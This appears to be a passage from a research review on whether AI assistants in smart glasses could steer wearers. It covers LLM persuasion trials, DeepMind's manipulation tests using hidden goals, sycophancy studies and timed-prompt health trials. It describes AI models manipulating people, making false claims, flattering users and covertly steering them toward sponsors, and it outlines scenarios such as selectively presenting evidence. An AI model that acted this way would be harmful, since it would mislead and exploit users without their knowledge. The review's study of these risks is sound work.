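- **Sponsored voice with disclosure:** it does the same, but says "sponsored" each time.
- **Sponsored text:** it sends the same words to the wearer's phone.

Half the people in each sponsored group would get a neutral assistant for the first month, to test whether the trust it earns makes later steering stronger. Receipts would show where people shopped and how much they spent in total, so the researchers could tell whether steering shifted purchases from rivals or added new ones. Every week, wearers would answer questions about the assistant's speed, accuracy and fairness, with a reward for correctly naming any business it favoured. Mixing the fairness question in with the others would make it less of a hint, and the neutral group's answers would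 show how often people suspect bias that isn't there.

If about a quarter of neutral choices went to marked businesses, the rule of thumb gives a sample of 300 wearers per group to detect a ten-point difference. At $299 a pair, 1,200 pairs of glasses would cost about $360,000, which is a lot for a university department but very little for a company that sells millions of pairs. An ethics board would have to approve the deception, and the researchers would need to explain everything to the wearers at the end and offer refunds.

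Rosenberg would be largely right if the sponsored voice still changed a third of choices in the second month and few wearers could name the favoured businesses. The sceptics would have the better case if the effect shrank week by week as people noticed the steering, or if it never appeared once wearers were paying. If a spoken disclosure cut the effect sharply, that would suggest the labels in the book experiment failed because of how they worked on a screen, not because people don't care who is paying.

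## Whether personal knowledge and a voice make an assistant more convincing

The chatbot that steered people towards sponsored books had no information about them beyond what they typed, and it had no voice. A wearable assistant could have much more information about its user, and it would speak. Rosenberg and the sceptics disagree about how much more persuasive these differences would make it. Most experiments on this question concern opinions, usually political ones, and most participants typed to a chatbot on a screen.

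### What moves opinions in a written chat

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

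To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models each participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained models on this information and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, less than most other changes they tested, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

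| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's basic training | 1.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies | 2.3 points for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
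| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the gain in the last row most likely comes from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful chatbot.

Instructing models to use facts made them more persuasive than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An automated checker rated 81 percent of the claims accurate, but the instruction to use facts cut the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims were therefore probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed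 their minds.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift in opinion. An operator that wanted to change wearers' opinions could therefore have a lasting effect, and it might gain more from a better-trained model than from a record of their lives.

### Why personal data seemed to matter more in an earlier trial

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment Francesco Salvi led before the book study, appears to contradict this. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a version of it in 2025. In the 2024 version, 820 people debated an assigned topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

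With those facts, GPT-4 had 81.7 percent higher odds than a human opponent of increasing people's agreement with its side. If a human had a 50 percent chance of doing so, GPT-4 would have about a 65 percent chance. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.3 percent higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

The two trials can disagree because they compare different things. The 81.7 percent figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. Dividing that odds ratio by the one for GPT-4 without the data (1.817/1.213) suggests that the data raised GPT-4's odds by about half. With only 150 debates in each condition, that estimate is very uncertain. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) also caution in *What Social Media Teaches Us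 About Accumulative AI Risks* that the study doesn't establish a separate effect of personalisation.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Salvi's team measured the odds of a higher answer on a five-point scale, while Hackenburg's team measured the average movement on a 100-point scale. A modest average shift can look large when expressed as a change in odds if many people are close to the next step on the scale.

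The conversations also differed. GPT-4 received demographic facts before a short, structured debate that gave it little chance to learn about its opponent. Hackenburg's participants chatted freely for about seven turns, so even a model with no personal data could read and answer their objections. A profile therefore probably had less to add.

*Tailored Truths* (2025) supports a cautious view of personalisation's effect. In its experiment, a chatbot that used personal information in debate moved people less than fixed written arguments did. A version that also used fabricated statistics was consistently more persuasive than the fixed arguments. Hackenburg's sample is almost a hundred times larger than Salvi's, so the small average benefit of personalisation in Hackenburg's trial is the better estimate for written political chats. It is a weaker guide to what an assistant could do with months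 of personal history, which neither of those two trials gave its models.

### The advantage of speed

A newer set of experiments explains why speech might make AI less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare and win. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people.

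The debaters typed replies that averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each. The AI's replies ran to 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it lost its advantage and only tied with debaters who had since received about eight hours of coaching.

A voice assistant faces a similar limit. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say, and few people would listen to that while walking down a street. An assistant in an earpiece would therefore have to leave out much of the information that helps AI persuade people in writing. It wouldn't have the long pauses that the researchers imposed, so it might lose less of its persuasiveness than the AI in their study. Even that slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. For comparison, *AI chatbots can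 persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, although a vote is harder to change than a rating.

Changing someone's opinion also doesn't guarantee a change in their behaviour. In the same set of experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. How much people said they had learned was strongly related to changes in attitude (r = 0.85) but not to changes in behaviour (r = -0.16). How well an assistant argues could therefore be a poor guide to whether it could get a wearer to sign a petition.

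### Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation

Developers have begun to test their own models for manipulation as well as persuasion. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The researchers count both misrepresenting the facts and exploiting a person's biases as manipulation.

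Participants gave an opinion, then either read one-sided information cards or chatted with the model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal in every chat. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics in some chats, and in others let it choose its own method but told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to commit to an action and to put money behind it.

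The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and the results varied by country and topic. It was least effective on health, according to DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). The model used manipulative tactics most when the researchers told it to, but using them more often didn't consistently make it more successful. So an auditor who counted guilt trips and false urgency in an assistant's transcripts would learn how it behaves, but not how much it changes people's minds.

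The studies can't fully separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary argument, because the model could use both in one chat. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". King adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King also says that DeepMind still plans to study audio, images, video and the ability to act on a user's behalf. Those features distinguish an assistant in glasses from the chatbot in these tests.

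### Speech compared with text

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on a voice model, describes a test of the model's persuasiveness with more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. Recorded clips in the AI's voice shifted people's hypothetical party preferences 78 percent as much as clips in a human voice. Very little of the effect remained a week later, when it was 0.8 percent for conversations with the AI and slightly negative for the AI clips. OpenAI rated the model's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as marginally medium. The model is now more than two years old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

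Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied longer spoken conversations. They asked 616 adults in the UK to rate from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it as they would a person. The rest recorded their own views. The researchers gave the model one of the two positions or none, and never told it to persuade.

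Compared with people who only recorded their views, those who heard the model argue that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points in that direction. The opposite argument moved people by 0.38 points. A model with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A company could therefore influence its wearers' politics without meaning to, by choosing a model that leans one way.

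On a 100-point scale, the largest of these shifts would be 9.6 points, close to the effects in the written trials. That suggests conversations keep much of their persuasive power when spoken. The experiment doesn't show whether voice adds anything, because it had no written version and its topic and instructions differed from those of the written trials. Participants found the conversations about equally persuasive whichever side the model took, although their opinions had moved by quite different amounts, so a wearer's own sense of whether an assistant has influenced her may be unreliable.

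Direct comparisons of speech and text are few and inconclusive. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, describe the earlier results as mixed. They found that people liked a brand more when the synthetic voice recommending it used intonation that fitted the meaning of its sentences, which suggests that some older studies may have tested poor speech. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) considers whether the medium might matter because it affects how human the assistant seems and how much mental effort it takes to follow. The effort could make speech either more or less persuasive, because a listener can't reread a sentence and so may miss a good argument or fail to notice a bad one.

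The kind of voice may matter more than the choice between speech and text. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) tested synthetic female voices in Mandarin. An authoritative delivery raised the share of listeners who chose the answer it emphasised from 22.7 to 77.3 percent, and exaggerating the delivery had no further effect. In a shopping task, an emotional voice had a much smaller effect, raising people's average intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76. The first effect is far larger than any in the political trials. People who don't know an answer may take confidence as a clue, and they would probably be harder to sway on an issue they care about. Still, a company can change its assistant's tone and apparent age and gender without changing the wording of its advice. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) examines these features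 in product recommendations.

There is even less evidence about familiar and cloned voices. Mirai's builders didn't test whether its cloned voice changes what the wearer believes. In a simple experiment, researchers could play a wearer the same weak argument in a stranger's voice, the voice of an assistant she has used for months, and her own voice. If she accepted it more often in the last two, the extra trust would come from the voice and not the argument.

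Speech could also increase an assistant's influence indirectly, because people say more aloud than in writing. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that people gave an AI interviewer substantially longer answers when speaking than when writing, and at a faster pace. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, studied 957 debates between university students and an AI and found that the spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the written ones. A voice assistant may therefore learn more about its wearer in a few minutes than a text chatbot does, even if its arguments are no more convincing.

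### Influence by agreeing

An assistant can also influence its wearer by agreeing with her. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system affirms a user's views whether or not they deserve it. All but about 40 of the 452 spoken conversations about feminism were sycophantic. People liked the sycophantic conversations more and found them more persuasive, but Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and how far opinions moved. This was a weak test because so few conversations lacked sycophancy. The margin of error allows an effect of roughly half a point in either direction, as large as some of the shifts in the experiment.

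Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer. Their main experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. They assigned each person at random to one of four conditions:

- **Sycophantic:** a chatbot that agreed with the user's views and supported them.
- **Neutral:** one that set out several perspectives without taking sides.
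- **Challenging:** one that questioned the user's reasoning.
- **None:** no chatbot, only surveys at the start and end.

People had 12 written conversations with a chatbot about personal matters such as relationships, work and habits. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that easy agreement could do some harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o.

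People generally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks, and by the end the sycophantic chatbot's users were nearly as inclined to ask it as to ask people. Feeling understood seemed to explain much of the difference, but feeling more certain did not.

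People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 58 percent of the neutral group would be more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic group. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others, so any change was in how they felt about that time. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people measurably less humble about their opinions or less likely to feel understood by other people.

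These effects are small, and nobody knows whether they would grow over a year, but the chatbots produced them without any memory of earlier sessions. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that trains its assistant to keep wearers happy could therefore make it more agreeable without intending to, which could lead people to consult it more often and compare its advice with their friends' views less often.

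Extended use doesn't always produce such effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had people use a chatbot for four weeks, assigning them to text or to different voices, including a warm, expressive one and a formal one. According to Li and colleagues, the updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely or troubled people use chatbots more.

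Li and colleagues argue that safety tests should follow such changes over time, because a series of replies can do harm even if each reply is harmless on its own. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a quarrel with a friend proves that others can't be trusted, and whose assistant keeps offering sympathy and a plausible reading of events. An assistant in glasses could make this better or worse, because it may have heard the quarrel itself, whereas a chatbot has only the user's account. It could point out that the friend had apologised, or it could learn that mentioning the apology annoys the user and stop mentioning it.

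### What the glasses would add

The personal information in these trials consisted mostly of survey answers. Glasses can also capture the wearer's surroundings, the people with her, and unspoken reactions such as a pause, a sigh or a turn of the head. Li and colleagues hypothesize that conversation and memory may link observation and influence more closely than social media feeds do.

Suppose a city plans to close a street to cars, and a company that sells smart glasses wants its customers to support the plan. A chatbot with a woman's age and party can select arguments that might appeal to her. An assistant in her glasses can mention how many cyclists were hurt on that street last year just after a van has forced her bicycle towards the kerb. The figure may be accurate and relevant. But if the assistant stays silent on days when the traffic is calm and the local shops are full of drivers,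 it is selecting her evidence in a way she cannot detect.

Live context may still add little to an assistant's persuasiveness. The woman can see the street for herself, and if the van frightened her, she may tell the assistant. She may be too busy watching the traffic to listen. The sensors may also misread her reactions. If profiles add so little to a written chat because people volunteer what matters to them, a video feed could add little for the same reason.

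### A trial of live context

Researchers could find out by giving everyone the same glasses and changing only what reaches the model. Wearers would go about their day and have ten short spoken conversations over two weeks, some about local policies and some about a real decision of their own. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) already does the second in writing, with propositions such as whether the participant should leave her job for a less stressful one. Before each conversation, the software would choose at random what to give the model:

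| Version | Personal history | Live scene | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | No | No | No |
| Profile | Yes | No | No |
| Profile and scene | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first three versions, the model would get only a transcript of her words. The last would add her tone of voice, pauses and head movements. *Just the Facts* (2026) takes a similar approach, removing one component at a time from AI conversations about conspiracy theories to see which components the effect depends on.

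The camera and microphones would run in every version, so the wearer couldn't tell from the device which one she had. The software would start conversations at times chosen in advance, because otherwise the effect of good timing could be mistaken for the effect of a better argument. Every version would have the same limits on length and on the number of factual claims, because otherwise a model with a video feed might be more persuasive simply because it said more. A separate control group would talk to the assistant about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

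Wearers would rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, and again a month later. For averages, the earlier rule of thumb becomes:

n ≈ 16σ²/d²

Here n is the number of conversations needed for each version, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings after adjusting for people's starting opinions, and d is the difference to be detected. If σ is 20 points, detecting a two-point benefit takes 1,600 conversations per version. With four versions, that means 640 wearers having ten conversations each, though the real number would be somewhat different because one person's conversations are related. Detecting a benefit of 0.43 points, the effect of personalisation in the written trials, would take about 34,600 conversations per version, which only a company with many users could easily arrange.

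If the third version scored several points higher than the second, that would mean seeing the wearer's surroundings makes an assistant more persuasive than a profile alone does. If only the last version showed a gain, the important sensors would be those that monitor the wearer, and an assistant could have much of that persuasive power without a camera.

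## Whether well-timed prompts change behaviour, and for how long

An assistant that argues no better than a chatbot could still influence its wearer by prompting them at what Fogg called the opportune moment. Builders of habit assistants rely on this idea, as does a café that pays to be mentioned when the wearer is tired. Health researchers have been testing the idea for about a decade, mostly with phones and wristbands, and mostly to get people to walk more.

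### Randomising the moment

A just-in-time prompt is a message that software sends when sensors suggest that someone is able and likely to act on it. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of such a system. Decision points are the times at which a prompt might help. At each one, a rule uses the person's situation, such as her location or how much she has moved, to choose whether to send a prompt and which one. The designers hope to change an immediate outcome, such as steps in the next half hour, and through it a longer-term one, such as heart health.

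A conventional trial gives the app to half the participants and compares the two halves. This can show whether the app works as a whole, but not when its prompts help. In a micro-randomised trial, the app randomly either sends a prompt or doesn't at each decision point. Someone with five decision points a day for six weeks is randomised 210 times, so her behaviour with a prompt can be compared with her own behaviour without one.

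Before each draw, the software checks whether she is available. A driver shouldn't get a message about stretching, so the software sends nothing and the analysis leaves that moment out. For the remaining moments, the researchers calculate

β(t) = E[Yₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = 1, Iₜ = 1] − E[Yₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = 0, Iₜ = 1]

Here A is 1 if the software sent a prompt at decision point t and 0 if it didn't, and I is 1 if the person was available. Y is the outcome that followed, and E is the average. The trial's main result is the average of β(t) over all the decision points, with more weight on those when more people were available. Since whether a prompt was sent was random, the moments with and without one should be alike in weather, mood and everything else.

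The method misses lasting changes in behaviour. Everyone gets prompts throughout the trial, so any lasting change from earlier prompts affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If a month of reminders had made someone a keen walker, she would walk a lot whether or not the next reminder came, and β would be close to zero. When β shrinks, people may be ignoring the prompts, or they may have formed the habit and no longer need them.

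Researchers can get round this by also assigning some people to different treatments at the outset. Qian and colleagues describe BariFit, a 120-day trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery, which combined the two methods. The trial assigned each participant a way of setting step goals at the start and randomised activity suggestions each day.

### HeartSteps

The best-known micro-randomised trial is HeartSteps, whose main results Predrag Klasnja and co-authors published in 2019. It ran for six weeks with 44 adults, 37 of whom were included in the analysis. The app was for people who sit a lot. A wristband counted participants' steps minute by minute, and their phones delivered the prompts.

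Each participant picked five times of day at least 90 minutes apart, typically around the commute, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. At each of these decision points, the app had a 30 percent chance of suggesting a walk of two to five minutes, a 30 percent chance of suggesting a minute or two of movement such as stretching (an "anti-sedentary" suggestion), and a 40 percent chance of sending nothing. It tailored the wording to the weather, place, time and day of the week. Participants could switch the suggestions off for up to eight hours. The app also sent nothing if someone seemed to be driving or had just been walking. That left 6,137 usable decision points out of 7,629.

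On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people typically took in the next half hour, an increase of 14 percent. This result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1 to +31 percent. Walking suggestions added 59 steps, or 24 percent (p = 0.02). Anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect on steps over the six weeks, though step counters measure stretching poorly.

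These averages hide a steep decline. Qian and colleagues fitted a straight line to the effect on the logarithm of the step count:

effect on day d = 0.507 − 0.018d

With the first day as d = 0, this converts to a 66 percent increase at the start and 16 percent by day 20. The effect of walking suggestions alone began at 107 percent, or 271 extra steps. The line reaches zero after about four weeks and then goes negative, probably because a straight line is the wrong shape for the last two weeks.

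In *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, Yu and Qian (2024) reanalysed the minute-by-minute records, allowing the effect of the prompts to change nonlinearly over time. They found that the prompts worked mainly in the first quarter of the trial, roughly the first ten days. The anti-sedentary suggestions started out stronger than the walking ones but faded sooner. Yu and Qian attribute this to people getting used to them, and think more varied wording might help.

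People began to respond about 10 minutes after a prompt, and the effect tapered off by about 40 minutes. The effect was stronger on weekdays and when someone had taken fewer than 56 steps in the previous half hour. These patterns are tentative and need checking by other researchers, because the study had only 37 people and made several such comparisons. But a company would look for patterns like these, because they identify when people are easiest to influence.

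Someone prompted to take a walk can finish an email first and leave 10 minutes later, but a wearer prompted to stop at a café may have passed it in ten seconds. HeartSteps therefore provides little evidence about prompts that need an immediate response, which might work better or worse than prompts to walk.

Participants in the pilot also missed about one suggestion a day because their phone was in a bag or a coat pocket, so the researchers raised the average from two suggestions a day to three. A voice in the ear would be much harder to miss. That could make each prompt more effective, or it could make the wearer tire of the prompts sooner.

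Even at face value, the gain is small. Three suggestions a day at 35 steps each add 105 steps, or about a minute of walking. Some of those steps might not be extra, because someone who walks when prompted may walk less later, as Qian and colleagues point out. In Yu and Qian's figures, walking suggestions raised the 40-minute step count by about 25 percent and the 60-minute count by about 14 percent, though the second figure isn't statistically significant. If the extra steps stopped at 40 minutes, the increase over the full hour would be about 17 percent, which is close to 14. So there is no clear sign that people walked less later in the hour, but they could still have done so in the evening.

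### Software that learns when to prompt

The first HeartSteps app had the same probability of sending a suggestion at every decision point. In later versions, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), a learning algorithm sets that probability from the time of day, the weather, recent activity and what it has learned about when people respond. The greater the predicted benefit of a prompt, the higher the probability. The app still chooses at random using that probability, so it sometimes sends nothing when a prompt seemed likely to help, and those moments provide a comparison.

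This is close to the feedback loop that worries Rosenberg, except that the participants agreed to it and the aim is to get them to walk. It also shows how pooled data help such a system. The researchers first learned what ordinary activity looks like from about 1,500 people who wore trackers for All of Us, a large American health study. That is more than ten times as many people as took part in any one HeartSteps trial. They then used the small trials to refine what they had learned.

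To find out whether learned timing works better than a fixed schedule, researchers would have to give some people one and some the other. The HeartSteps II trial doesn't make this comparison. Its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, by Spruijt-Metz and colleagues, describes a single group who wear a Fitbit for at least ten hours a day and get randomised prompts for twelve months. This design could show whether individual prompts still have an effect in month ten, provided enough people are still wearing the tracker by then.

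Missing data are a serious problem over a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from just ten HeartSteps II participants, whom the researchers selected partly because less than 40 percent of their key data were missing. That is a sensible way to choose data for modelling how a person's behaviour changes. But people who keep up their measurements for a year are probably unusually committed, so a lasting effect in them would overstate how well the prompts work for most people.

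Results without a comparison group can be badly misleading. *Bloom* (2025) tested an activity app with a built-in language model for four weeks, and participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. But the control group also improved, and the increase was 692 steps smaller in the group with the AI features, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI did change people's intentions, helping them write more varied and personal exercise plans, but it had no measurable effect on how much they walked.

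Another small trial also suggests that the effects of prompts are short-lived. In *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, a three-week pilot, heart rates half an hour after a prompt rose significantly only in the second week, and the effect had gone by the third. In *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults*, Oba, Moriishi and colleagues (2025) say they ran their own pilot trial because study designs vary so much that researchers had not yet sufficiently established whether momentary prompts work.

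### Prompts through glasses and earbuds

*WSCoach* (Zhang, Janaka and colleagues, 2025) used audio glasses to help people stop saying words they dislike in their own speech, such as "like" or swear words. The wearer lists the words in advance. When she says one, the glasses play it back within a second or two as a "spearcon", a recording of the word sped up until it barely sounds like speech. The researchers compared the glasses with Orai, a phone app that analyses a conversation afterwards. Both reduced the unwanted words, and the glasses appeared more effective in the long run.

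*Earinter* (Fang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than Mirai's, comes closer to a complete feedback loop. It aims to slow down fast eaters using ordinary Honor earbuds. The earbuds contain a sensor that picks up the wearer's voice through her bones during calls, and it also detects chewing. The sensor can't reliably detect swallowing, so the software counts a swallow whenever the gap between two chews exceeds 0.8 seconds or is one and a half times the recent average. It then estimates chews per swallow, with an average error of about 3.7.

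If she is eating too fast, a voice in the earbud says something like "Slow down" or tells her how many chews she is short of 25. It waits at least 30 seconds before speaking again, because people in a pilot found shorter gaps more annoying. If she slows down, it stays quiet. This is almost literally Rosenberg's thermostat, except that it picks its words at random from a library GPT-4o helped write instead of learning which work best on her.

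Fourteen people in their twenties used the system for 13 days. Video of their meals had confirmed that they were fast eaters. After one day without help, they spent five days with just a reminder before each meal and five days with the full system, which added the spoken prompts and a summary after the meal. Half had the full system first. A day without reminders, prompts or summaries followed each five-day phase.

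| Days | Help from the system | Chews per swallow |
|---|---|---|
| First day | None | 15.0 |
| Reminder phase | Before the meal | 17.9 |
| Day after the reminder phase | None | 18.6 |
| Full-system phase | Before, during and after the meal | 26.4 |
| Day after the full-system phase | None | 26.3 |

All fourteen chewed more with the full system than with the reminder. They also ate about 10 grams less per minute on average, though four didn't slow down by that measure. Twelve preferred the full system to the alternatives. The effect is large compared with most nudges, and it is among the best evidence that a voice in the ear can change what someone is doing at that moment.

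Participants received the prompts together with summaries of their results after each meal, so the summaries may have caused some of the improvement. Participants also weighed their food and filmed themselves eating, which would make most people think about how they eat. They still did this, and wore the earbuds, on the days without prompts. The study therefore shows that the change lasted through a day without spoken prompts, but not that it would last at meals without the earbuds, weighing and filming.

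Part of the gain may also have disappeared within a week. Seven people used the full system first and then had the reminder phase. If they had kept up 26 chews per swallow, the average for the reminder phase would have been about 20, even if the reminder had done nothing for the other seven. The actual average was 17.9. This is a rough inference from group averages.

### When the novelty wears off

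In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether "self-modelling", which presents people with an ideal version of themselves, loses its effect over time. In the video version, software put the participant's face on the body of a fitter person doing the exercise. In the audio version, a clone of the participant's voice gave a short motivational message fitted to that day's goals and mood. A control group had neither. Every day, all participants held a wall-sit (sitting with the back against a wall and no chair) for as long as possible and did as many crunches as they could.

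The first experiment lasted a week and had 28 participants. The researchers measured progress as a percentage of each person's first-day performance. By the end, the video group was 62 percentage points ahead of the control group on crunches, but its lead on wall-sits could easily have been due to chance. The cloned-voice group was 24 points ahead of the control group on crunches and 47 points behind on wall-sits, but the margins of error were too wide to show whether the voice had any effect.

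That result is disappointing for Mirai, which also relies on a cloned voice, but it isn't conclusive. The audio group had ten people, who heard the message once, before exercising. Several found the voice unnatural or funny, and one said that once you start exercising, you basically stop thinking about it. Mirai would speak at the moment of temptation, and He and colleagues didn't test that timing.

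The second experiment dropped the audio and followed 31 people for four weeks, 18 of them from the first experiment. In the last week, the video group was still ahead by 31 points on wall-sits and 28 on crunches, and both differences were statistically significant. But its progress slowed after about two weeks, and in the final week the two groups improved at about the same rate. Interest in the exercises peaked around days five to seven and then fell. Participants complained that the videos were repetitive.

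The nudge stopped producing new gains, but people kept the ones they had. He and colleagues think participants had adopted the ideal self in the video as their own standard. A simpler explanation is that the videos got people to try harder in the first fortnight, which made them stronger in the second, whatever they thought of the videos by then. If so, the result may not extend to prompts that influence a preference, such as for one café, because a preference doesn't depend on muscle. The videos also continued to the end, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept their gains without them.

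Only 15 of the 31 participants stayed to the end. In the control group, those who stayed had been keener from the start than those who left. The video group showed no such difference, so dropout probably made the video's advantage look smaller than it was.

People also stop wearing the devices. Wang, Abusafia and colleagues (2022), in *The Nudging Effect on Tracking Activity*, gave 28 people a Fitbit for six months and sent half of them a monthly email encouraging them to wear it. Most of the emails were associated with a 5 to 20 percent increase in wearing, although one that said a third of participants had been slacking seemed to backfire slightly. The researchers left out anyone who hadn't opened that month's email, which probably makes the emails look more effective than they were. Wearing still declined over time in both groups.

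### If the wearer didn't choose the goal

Everybody in these trials already wanted to do what the prompts reminded them to do. HeartSteps participants joined a study about being more active, Earinter's users had described themselves as fast eaters, and the people who tried WSCoach chose the words they wanted to stop using. A sponsor who wants the wearer to buy an energy bar can't rely on that motivation, so the results may overstate what a sponsor could achieve.

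HeartSteps may also understate a sponsor's potential influence, because it tried to get people out of their chairs, whereas a sponsor may only need to redirect someone who is already on her way. Suppose 100 wearers walk past two cafés and ten of them would stop for coffee anyway, five at each. A prompt as effective as the average HeartSteps suggestion would bring in 1.4 extra customers. If the assistant instead steered people who had already decided to stop, as effectively as the chatbots that promoted sponsored books, the sponsor would gain 3.4 customers from its rival. Both figures rely on effects measured in other settings, but they show why a company might not try to create new desires.

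A sponsor could also combine the two. An assistant might suggest a walk but always recommend a route past the sponsor's café, and anyone who measured only the wearer's steps would conclude that the assistant was working properly.

The decline over time would matter less to a sponsor who needs only one purchase than to a wearer who has to keep walking for years to help her heart. After that purchase, the company behind the assistant could move on to the next sponsor. None of these trials shows whether a new product would revive the wearer's interest. It may if she has only grown tired of one message, but if she has grown tired of the assistant's voice, prompts from later sponsors and prompts for her own goals will both be less effective.

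### How small effects add up

People who worry about all-day assistants often argue that tiny influences accumulate. Whether they do depends on how much of each day's effect is left the next morning. Suppose that each day's prompts add 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a wearer picks the sponsor's café. Simply adding this up gives 36.5 points in a year. But if people forget, the total on day t is

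xₜ = r·xₜ₋₁ + aₜ

where aₜ is what that day adds and r is the share of the total that persists overnight. If a stays the same every day, the total climbs until the overnight loss equals the daily gain, and levels off at a/(1 − r). People may also become less responsive, so the table includes cases in which each day's addition is 10 percent smaller than the last.

| Persists overnight | Daily addition | Highest total | Total on day 30 |
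|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Stays at 0.1 | Levels off at 1 point | 0.96 |
| 50% | Stays at 0.1 | Levels off at 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 90% | Shrinks by 10% a day | 0.39 on days 9 and 10 | 0.14 |
| 50% | Shrinks by 10% a day | 0.15 on day 3 | 0.01 |

In the third case, the total peaks eight or nine days after the first prompt and then fades, even though the prompts continue. The 10 percent figure is invented but plausible, since the drop in HeartSteps from 66 to 16 percent over 20 days works out at about 7 percent a day. With that rate and 90 percent persistence, the total would peak at about 0.45 points on day 11.

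The result depends heavily on r. If 99 percent persisted instead of 90 and the daily addition stayed the same, the total would level off at 10 points instead of 1. Earinter's results are compatible with either figure. People kept about 99 percent of their gain in chewing on the day without prompts, but the low average in the reminder phase suggests that perhaps 90 percent or less persisted overnight.

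These cases would be hard to tell apart in a short trial. After two weeks, the total would be 0.8 points with 90 percent persistence and 1.3 points with 99 percent. If a fifth of people choose the café anyway, detecting that difference would take nearly 90,000 wearers per group, by the earlier rule of thumb for comparing two success rates. After two months, the totals would be 1.0 and 4.5 points, and about 2,000 wearers per group would be enough.

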